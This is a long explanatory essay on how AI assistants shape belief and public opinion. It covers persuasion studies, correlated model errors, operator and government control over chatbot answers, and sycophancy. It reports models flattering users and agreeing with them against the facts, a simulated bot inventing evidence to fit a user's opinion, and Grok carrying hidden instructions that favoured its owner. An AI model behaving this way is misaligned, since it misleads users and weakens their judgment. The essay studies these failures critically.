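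The same method can make people's beliefs less accurate. In experiments reported in 2026, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The model raised belief in the theory about as effectively as it lowered it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories, but users of a commercial assistant usually can't see whether it has been given such an instruction.

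### Could AI moderate public opinion?

Several commentators think ordinary chatbot use could affect public opinion the way those experiments affected individuals. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, distinguishes media that split people's sense of reality, such as the printing press and social media, from media that bring it together, such as American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the televisions in use at dinnertime showed one of three network newscasts. He thinks chatbots resemble the networks because they respond to everyone in much the same way until a user gives them context.

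Matthews's example is the killing of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot in her car in Minneapolis. People on X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over, and Grok said she had not. Many conservatives in the thread disliked this answer. Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company, but he reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

The philosopher Dan Williams argues more broadly that language models are "a technocratising force" that returns to experts the influence social media took away (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, he draws a comparison with Walter Lippmann, who proposed a century ago that bureaus of specialists gather facts for a public with no time to find them. A chatbot can do this for one person at a time and patiently answer repeated objections. This is close to what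 people lack in the epistemic chaos Satta describes. Kotran is also optimistic because AI companies depend on lawyers, bankers and other professionals who need accurate answers, which gives the companies a commercial incentive to build accurate models even if they don't care about public debate.

John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times tried to estimate the effect in March 2026. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), he used the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. A critical reply by James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026) explains the method. Burn-Murdoch had language models play users, gave half of them opinions based on the survey, and had them discuss politics with the main chatbots. He then calculated each simulated user's new opinion as 80 percent of the old one plus 20 percent of the chatbot's. Hvylya reports that all the chatbots drew people away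 from the extremes, Grok towards the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left.

The weighting guarantees much of this result. Put opinions on a scale from −100 (far left) to 100 (far right), and suppose a chatbot at −10 talks to users at −80 and 80. Their new positions are

0.8 × (−80) + 0.2 × (−10) = −66 and 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × (−10) = 62.

The gap between them shrinks by a fifth, from 160 to 128, and would do so whatever position the chatbot took, as long as it told both users the same thing. If the chatbot instead moved halfway from the centre towards each user, to −40 and 40, the gap would still shrink by a tenth. The simulation can therefore show where chatbots stand and how much they adapt to users, but not how far real people would move.

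Rosen-Birch disputes the 20 percent figure. Burn-Murdoch based it on a study of AI persuasion in *Science*, but the researchers in that study had told models to persuade people, and ordinary chatbots usually have no such instruction. Rosen-Birch also doubts that a model playing a voter responds to persuasion as a real voter would, and objects that the analysis leaves out chatbots' habit of agreeing with their users. These are good objections to the size of the estimate, but they are weaker against the finding that the chatbots' own positions are fairly central.

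Other evidence on that finding is mixed. In *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), researchers led by Chalmers University of Technology had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on Swedish political issues. Five stayed near the middle, while Grok departed from it on migration, crime and gender. But in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) gave five models invented voter profiles during Japan's 2026 election, and all five steered left-leaning profiles to the Communist Party. Advice that matches a party to a voter's stated views need not moderate those views.

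Matthews's claim that chatbots treat everyone alike also needs a small correction. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) had 160 American users ask the same questions with ChatGPT's memory on and off. With memory on, its answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, a shift too small for most people to notice.

The centrist position is also not always right. If one side is correct about whether a vaccine causes a disease, a chatbot that moved people towards the centre would make those on that side less accurate. Matthews concedes a similar problem with television, whose consensus was narrow. In 1961, for example, CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation. Williams calls his own argument highly speculative, according to Hvylya. The effect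 may also be small either way. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news, whatever AI does.

### What exhausted people would do otherwise

Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that we can't tell whether a chatbot harms someone without asking what would have happened if she hadn't used it. In Satta's account, the alternatives to continuing to inquire are partisanship, scepticism and disengagement. A fallible assistant compares better with those than with an afternoon of research in a good library.

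Take the person who believes nothing. The Reuters Institute (2026) uses the term "epistemic nihilism" for the view that no source of knowledge can be trusted. If a true belief is worth 1 and a false one costs w, believing an assistant that is right with probability p beats believing nothing when

p > w ÷ (1 + w).

If a true belief does as much good as a false one does harm, deferring to an assistant that is right more than half the time is better than having no belief. Deferring to one that is right 90 percent of the time is worse than having no belief only if a false belief does more than nine times as much harm as a true one does good. That could easily be the case when the question is whether a mushroom is edible, but it rarely is for the news.

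People who avoid the news stand to gain if an assistant brings them back to it for the occasional question. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports trials with 2,858 people in which talking to an AI increased political knowledge about as much as searching the web. Someone too tired to search would presumably have learned nothing without the AI, so their gain could be larger, though the trials did not select tired people.

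An AI assistant and a partisan source are more evenly matched. A partisan outlet may report most events accurately and still consistently mislead its audience about whatever embarrasses its side. Most assistants seem less one-sided than that, and they will contradict a user's party when it is wrong on the facts. But a conservative who chooses Grok because it shares her views on immigration may have found another partisan source. Deferring to an assistant also leaves a person worse off if she would otherwise have read two careful newspapers, or if she could have left the question open without harm.

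### Conditions a user can check

Lange draws a practical rule from the philosophical debate. A user should defer by default to an AI with a proven advantage over her, unless the question lies outside the area where the AI has been tested, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or she has relevant information that the AI probably did not consider. He thinks few current systems have earned this default, though he says certain medical imaging tools come close. It is harder for a general chatbot to qualify, because nobody has tested it on every subject it answers questions about.

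The easiest condition for an ordinary user to check is whether she knows something the chatbot doesn't. A woman asking about a painkiller knows whether she has mentioned her kidney disease, and can mention it even when tired. She can also check one other source for disagreement, preferably one that isn't a chatbot.

She will find it harder to tell whether the assistant is reliable on her kind of question. Her own experience will help with recipes, but for drug interactions or tax law she needs published tests of the version she is using, and those often come out after the company has replaced it. She can't detect a consistent political slant from her own conversations, since she sees only the answers it gives her. Outside researchers can detect one, as the Swedish study did, so in practice she would be relying on their judgment about when to defer to the AI.

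Lange's rule can justify accepting a chatbot's answer without working through the evidence. Treating a chatbot as the sole arbiter is much harder to justify under the rule, because a person who never consults another source will not find out when a reliable one disagrees.

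## What changes when many people defer to the same system

Someone who relies on an accurate assistant to answer her questions will usually end up with more true beliefs. If everyone in her town does the same, each person also benefits, but the town as a whole can become worse at getting things right.

The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the probability of that is

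Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k) ≈ 0.98, summing from k = 51 to k = 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 101. Now suppose all 101 adopt the answer of one adviser that is right 90 percent of the time. Each person's accuracy rises from 60 to 90 percent, but the majority is now wrong whenever the adviser is, so its error rate rises from 2 percent to 10. Everyone is also wrong at the same time, which leaves nobody to point out the mistake.

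The group loses accuracy even if people defer only some of the time. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI with a built-in bias. They changed their answer in about 33 percent of the cases where the AI disagreed. If the 101 voters changed their answers at the same rate, each would be right about 70 percent of the time. But when the adviser was wrong, each voter's chance of being right would fall to about 40 percent (0.6 × 0.67), and the majority would nearly always be wrong too. The group would be right about 90 percent of the time, the same as if everyone had deferred completely. When the adviser is wrong, the majority is more likely to be wrong than right once voters change their answers in more than one in six disagreements, because each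 voter's chance of being right then falls below 50 percent (0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5).

A minority of followers has a similar effect. If 21 of the 101 always follow the adviser and the other 80 judge for themselves, the majority is right about 93 percent of the time. With 31 followers, it is right about 90 percent of the time.

However, 98 percent is a flattering baseline. It assumes independence, meaning that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely, and real populations are nowhere near that. People read the same newspapers, went to the same schools and copy their friends. Suppose the 101 voters form three camps of nearly equal size, each camp repeats what its own news source reports, and each source is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right when at least two sources are, which happens

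0.8³ + (3 × 0.8² × 0.2) ≈ 0.90

of the time. A public like that would lose nothing as a group by switching to the adviser.

The theorem also works in reverse when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If a popular misconception means that each of 101 independent voters is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is wrong 98 percent of the time, and the adviser is much more accurate. In a group of this size, switching to the adviser reduces accuracy only if people are right more than about 56 percent of the time on their own.

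### Asking a second assistant

Consulting a second assistant restores less of the lost independence when it tends to make the same mistakes as the first, and choosing one from a different company reduces this overlap only slightly. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared the errors of 15 models on a broad mix of questions and found a correlation of 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies. On a harder set of questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

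Suppose two assistants are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.46. The chance that both are wrong is

0.1² + (0.46 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.051.

When the first assistant is wrong, the second is also wrong about half the time. If their errors were unrelated, the second would be wrong one time in ten.

A user who consults two assistants can notice an error when their answers differ, but assistants that are both wrong often give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. On exam-style questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong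 chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

Given the 60 percent figure, a user who gets the same answer from both assistants can raise her confidence from 90 percent to about 96.5 percent. If the assistants' errors were unrelated, she could raise it to 99.6 percent. A second assistant is worth asking, but its agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. Asking many more may not help. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time and the best single model 90.5 percent, even though 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

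Better models won't necessarily fix this. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found the same when models judged which of two answers was better. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as between Google's Gemini models (0.40), but at only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. A weaker model can therefore be a more independent check than another top one, though it will raise more false alarms. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. In a fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), one of Google's Gemma models and a larger Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did.

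*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a more alarming figure, a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini when they forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Spiro describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise". The correlation probably exaggerates how much they have in common, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconceptions.

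His results for humans are more reassuring. The combined forecasts of people on Metaculus, a forecasting site, were much more accurate than those of any of the three models. They also showed no clear sign of moving towards the models' views after ChatGPT came out, once Spiro adjusted for all forecasts moving towards the truth. But the test had less than a one in four chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated, and keen forecasters are probably among the people least likely to defer to a chatbot.

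### Do opinions and writing become more alike?

Experiments on writing have found a trade-off much like Condorcet's. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises research by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which ideas from an AI made individual stories better but also more similar to one another.

AI help can change an essay's conclusion as well as its style. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Neutral essays were nearly 70 percent more common among people who had the chatbot write much of their text. These people chose to use it heavily, so they may have cared less about the question to begin with. The researchers avoided that problem in a second test, in which three companies' models revised 86 student essays on self-driving cars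 written before ChatGPT existed. The students' own revisions had changed the essays in many different directions, but all three companies' models moved them in roughly the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar.

In programming, the similarity seems to be more superficial. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, analysed 61,565 entries to data-science contests. By May 2026, about 92 percent of the entries that set an arbitrary starting number for their random calculations used 42, a programmers' joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Variable names and routine code had also become more alike since ChatGPT came out, but contestants' methods for solving the problems were as varied as before.

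Burtch thinks only the details converged because contestants chose the method themselves and delegated the details to the AI. If he is right, people's views will converge when they ask an assistant what to think, but not when they only ask it to polish an argument. Contestants could also win a prize by being different, an incentive that someone asking about a trade dispute doesn't have.

There is little direct evidence that AI is narrowing public opinion. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) revisits an earlier finding by the same author that conservatives' comments became more uniform after ChatGPT appeared. A reanalysis of six million comments, using a measure that ignores length, found no such change. The two political camps had grown more alike, but that convergence ended before ChatGPT arrived.

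In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six assistants, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, or chat about travel instead. The six assistants changed people's views in much the same way, but opinions did not converge. Their standard deviation rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, though the rise was not clearly different from the one among people who talked about travel. The gap between Democrats and Republicans stayed about the same. When people had discussed the same proposals with one another in organised groups, both the spread and the party gap had shrunk. The lack of convergence with the assistants counts against Burn-Murdoch's simulation, in which chatbots drew everyone towards the centre, though one ten-minute conversation can't show what years of use would do.

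### Who can change the answers

Epistemic power is the ability to influence what other people believe and which questions they consider settled. If many people treat an assistant as an authority, its operator gains this kind of power, whether or not the company wants it.

The company chooses the text that the model learns from. It also trains the model on ratings of sample answers, so whoever writes the guidelines for raters helps decide what a good answer about abortion looks like. Before each conversation, the company can insert instructions, known as a system prompt, that users don't normally see, and it can change these in minutes. It also decides which websites the assistant searches and which questions it declines. In 2024, for example, Google had Gemini refuse questions about elections. Advertising gives the company a commercial motive to shape answers. OpenAI announced in January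 2026 that it would test adverts in ChatGPT and promised that they would not influence its answers, but users can't check this from their own conversations.

Grok, the assistant run by Elon Musk's company xAI, has the best-documented history of changes to its instructions. In February 2025, users found an instruction telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation. In July, Grok praised Hitler after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and the company apologised.

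A less conspicuous change to Grok that July may be more instructive. According to The New York Times, Grok named misinformation as part of the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and a day later the new version named low birth rates. Anyone who asked only after the change would have seen a normal, fluent answer.

Governments also influence what these systems say. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical standard issued in 2024 to implement the rules, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of test questions that it ought not to answer, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. Developers should also reject a source of training text if more than 5 percent of it is illegal or harmful. When DeepSeek's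 chatbot became popular abroad in early 2025, users soon noticed that it would not discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

The US federal government is using its power as a customer to set standards for AI models. Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in federal agencies in July 2025, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explained how to apply it in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Models that agencies buy must be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty, and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors must measure and disclose their models' political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing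 policies, and the memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB renews it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

The rule against hidden slants is sensible and seems to cover an instruction like the one Grok received in February 2025, but it is hard to decide what counts as neutral. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026) that when the Washington Post tested models on about 29 sensitive issues, GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning arguments 43 percent of the time, both sides 47 percent, and never the right-leaning side alone. Yet the Swedish researchers found that five of six models stayed near the middle. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) notes that a single model may lean right on immigration and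 left on reproductive rights, so an overall score can mislead.

Under proposed contract terms, the government would test models itself and could end a contract if a model failed, 商傳媒 reports. This would give officials a say in what counts as the middle. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still had major objections to a revised version, Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. In October the Pentagon issued its own guidance on applying the principles, Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

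The American rules are much narrower than China's because they apply only to what agencies buy. They could still affect the public if companies find it easier to train one model for all their customers. Companies can also influence the government. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues warn that an agency that buys a model also takes on the values its developer trained into it, which no voter approved.

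### How far a slanted assistant moves people

In several experiments, people have used an assistant with a hidden slant. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans play a mayor dividing a budget among four services, with advice from a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal one raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. People who noticed the slant changed their budgets about as much as those who did not.

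An assistant can shift people's views just by suggesting text as they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), people used a writing tool whose suggestions favoured one side of a debate about social media, which affected both what they wrote and what they said they believed afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, extended the work to 2,582 people and subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Attitudes moved towards the tool's position by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift, which surprised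 Williams-Ceci, as she says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), gives an idea of how far an owner could shift users' opinions by trying. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with models instructed to persuade them. Leading models moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that, on the same kind of task, AI beat ordinary people by 8.2 points and people selected through a persuasion tournament by 5.6.

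Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the developer's choices affected persuasiveness more than the model's size did. Two releases of GPT-4o, built on a base model of the same size but then trained differently, differed by about 3 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than 1 point, so a model's owner would not need to know much about its users to persuade them. Asking the models for more facts and evidence made them more persuasive but made their claims less accurate.

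An everyday assistant isn't instructed to persuade, so its effect is probably smaller, but there may still be some effect. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), three models favoured Joe Biden without anyone telling them to, and voters who discussed the election with them moved towards him.

Users can protect themselves to some extent. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that an assistant persuades people less when they see it as politically biased. Warnings failed in the autocomplete experiments, perhaps because a suggested half-sentence gives people little to argue with, whereas they can argue with a chatbot they distrust. Users may also misjudge what has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), which compared AI summaries with user reviews, the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it above the reviews.

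All of these experiments were short, and most participants heard only one side. Outside the laboratory, people also hear opposing views from friends, newspapers and rival politicians. Nobody has yet run a trial in which people use a slanted assistant for a year, so it is unclear whether the effects would add up or wear off.

### Switching, open models and older gatekeepers

A user who dislikes an assistant's slant can switch to another, and many people already use more than one. This limits how openly an owner can slant an assistant. Switching helps less against slants that users don't notice, and even less if the alternatives make the same mistakes. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, adds that when people look for a model that matches their views, debate still moves from public places into private chats, where others can't correct them.

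Open-weight models weaken an owner's control more directly. Anyone who downloads one can retrain it and run it without the company's hidden instructions. In February 2025, for example, the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. But someone has to do this work, and a person too tired to check an answer is unlikely to install her own model. Open models also make it inexpensive to persuade people with AI. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a small open model, with extra training, became about as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o.

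The market for assistants is concentrated, though less so than it was. By Pew's figures, about nine in ten American chatbot users, or 44 percent of all American adults, use ChatGPT. Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT received roughly two thirds of visits to chatbot websites at the start of 2026, down from nearly nine tenths a year earlier, while Gemini received about a fifth. If ChatGPT shifted its American users' views on an issue by 2 points, the average for all American adults would move by about 0.9 points.

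Concentration alone is not new. American television news was at least as concentrated when the major networks dominated it as AI assistant use is now, and Google handles around 90 percent of web searches. These older gatekeepers also had slants.

A search engine influences which pages a reader opens, but she can still see where they disagree and who published each one. An assistant merges the pages into one text, and so controls how much of the disagreement she sees. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real queries to several systems. A GPT model with web search cited a median of three sources, while an ordinary page of Google results listed nine or ten. Only about a quarter of the 100 websites each used most were the same. The GPT model drew far more on encyclopaedias and news outlets and used almost nothing from social media, which many readers would consider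 an improvement.

Huang and colleagues also report that answers based on a web search contain up to 60 percent fewer hedging words, such as "perhaps", than answers the GPT model gave from memory. They say the answers kept their confident language, but their own figures don't quite support this, because words expressing certainty also became rarer, by as much as half. The answers were blunter overall, which may be partly justified, since a model that has just looked something up has less reason to hedge.

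Outsiders also have more difficulty checking an assistant for bias than a broadcaster. When CBS broadcast a slanted report, its rivals and critics could watch the same programme. An assistant writes a new answer for each person, sometimes adjusted to what that person already believes, so an outsider has to collect thousands of answers to find a pattern. Users caught Grok's fixation on South Africa within hours, largely because it replies in public on X, but most conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are private.

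## What happens when an assistant tells each user what they want to hear

An assistant can mislead people even when nobody has deliberately biased it, because it tends to favor the user's existing views. Agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. A landlord and a tenant who describe the same dispute to the same chatbot may both come away believing they were in the right.

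### How training rewards agreement

Companies usually train a model to predict text first and then adjust it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices and give each answer a score. It then adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the person asking, the reward model learns to score agreement more highly.

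Raters seem to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found this tendency even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may prefer agreement because it feels kinder or because they share the user's mistake.

Shapira and colleagues show how a weak preference can become a strong habit. In their idealised version of training,

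new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score),

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a user says something false, and the model initially goes along with it 30 percent of the time. Raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction in 55 comparisons out of 100, which a standard reward model turns into a difference in score of ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.2. If β is 10, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 7.4, and the model now agrees 76 percent of the time. The raters were almost indifferent, but the model they trained is not.

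The same push has much less effect when the model was already nearly certain to correct the user. A model that initially agreed 1 percent of the time would end up agreeing 7 percent of the time. Sycophancy should therefore be worse on questions where the model could have gone either way.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common, and the effect grew with the number of answers. On the other prompts it made sycophancy rarer, so feedback from raters discourages sycophancy on most questions of this kind.

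### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented failure is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and started withdrawing it four days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

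OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

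Thumbs-up data may be especially prone to this problem. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions will reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they hold any mistaken belief the question contains. The GPT-4o case fits the conjecture but can't confirm it, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

### How sycophantic are newer models?

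Later models are still sycophantic. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from the generation before GPT-6. With no special instructions, it agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80 percent of the time on three sets of two-option questions, where a model that ignored those views would average about 50 percent. They also tested three other versions that differed only in their hidden instructions. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable.

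| Version of GPT-5.4-mini | Told both sides of the same conflict that they weren't at fault | Accuracy after a user kept pushing a wrong answer | Accuracy on exam-style questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 19% | 82% | 53% |
| No special instructions | 25% | 60% | 54% |
| Mildly agreeable | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Strongly agreeable | 63% | 9% | 54% |

The last column shows that the instructions hardly affected the model's accuracy on exam-style questions when no user was pressing it. All four versions would therefore score about the same on an ordinary accuracy test.

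In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 54 models from eight companies the same descriptions of decisions and told them which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more reasons for the user's leaning than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear trend in this measure of sycophancy since 2024.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the widely quoted finding that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. This appears to mean percentage points. On general requests for advice, for example, humans endorsed what the person had done or planned in 39 percent of cases, and the models' rate was about 48 points higher. The models also sided with the writer in 51 percent of posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the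 wrong. The human rate for these posts is zero because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict. The models tested date from the GPT-4o period.

### What an assistant's agreement is worth

Suppose a user is 60 percent sure that her employer has broken the law, and asks an assistant, which agrees with her. She assumes it would agree 90 percent of the time if she were right and 30 percent of the time if she were wrong. Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, which means that it should triple her odds:

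- Before asking, her odds are 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5.
- After one consultation they are 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, which is a confidence of 82 percent.
- After two they are 4.5 × 3 = 13.5, or 93 percent.

But if the assistant would have agreed with her either way, the ratio is 1, and she should still be 60 percent sure. If 100 people in her position were each 93 percent confident, about 40 would be wrong, not the 7 they expected. Even with an honest assistant, she shouldn't give the second answer full weight, because the same system will probably repeat any error it made the first time.

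Real assistants are somewhere in between. If an assistant agrees with 95 percent of users who are right and 70 percent of users who are wrong, its agreement should raise her confidence only from 60 to 67 percent. Its disagreement is much more informative, because it rarely disagrees with people who are right. The ratio is then 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or one sixth, so her confidence should drop to 20 percent. Anyone who knows that an assistant is sycophantic should therefore give its disagreement much more weight than its agreement.

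### Whether a perfectly rational user would be safe

The user's only mistake in this example was to overestimate how much she could learn from the assistant's agreement. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether flawless reasoning would protect someone like her. They were trying to explain cases in which people became convinced of outlandish things after long conversations with chatbots. One accountant came to believe he was trapped in a false universe.

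In the simulation, a user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion, choosing it with a probability that matches her current belief. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth, and reports one. An impartial bot picks at random, while a sycophantic bot reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, inventing it if necessary. The user updates her belief by the rules of probability, assuming the bot is impartial.

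The user almost never becomes 99 percent sure of the false claim when the bot is impartial, but she does so half the time when it is always sycophantic. The rest of the time, the sycophantic bot leaves her just as sure of the truth. The bot has no goal of its own in either case. It reinforces whichever opinion she happens to voice early on, which makes her more likely to voice it again.

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. Stopping the bot from inventing evidence helped but did not solve the problem, because the bot could still choose which true facts to report. Warning the user helped more. A user who knew the bot might be sycophantic, and estimated how sycophantic it was as they talked, rarely became sure of the false claim. This still happened more often than with an impartial bot, unless the bot was so sycophantic that she could easily tell. Surprisingly, when the remedies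 were combined, a bot that only selected true facts misled the warned user more often than one that made things up, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect.

The paper's title calls the user "ideal," but the unwarned user is ideal only in how she reasons, because she starts from the false premise that the bot is impartial. The warned user has no false premise, and a result in probability theory called Ville's inequality limits her chance of becoming confident in a falsehood. If she starts at 50 percent and is right about which bots are possible and how likely each is, her chance of ever becoming 99 percent sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over those bots. That could still be a lot of people if hundreds of millions use the same assistant. But most of the danger in the model comes from users not knowing what kind of source they are talking to.

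*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes the related argument that evidence chosen to fit a person's current guess raises her confidence without bringing her closer to the truth. It applies this to a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people try to discover a rule that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obey. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up" and is then shown 8, 10, 12 will feel vindicated, although the rule is "numbers going up". Examples chosen this way can't show her that her guess is wrong, even though they all obey the real rule.

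### Experiments with flattering assistants

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those whose chatbot criticised them, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

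People also preferred the chatbot that endorsed them. In the live conversations, they rated its answers about 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. They trusted it more and often called it "objective" or "fair". People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI and not a person, but the reply influenced their judgment just as much.

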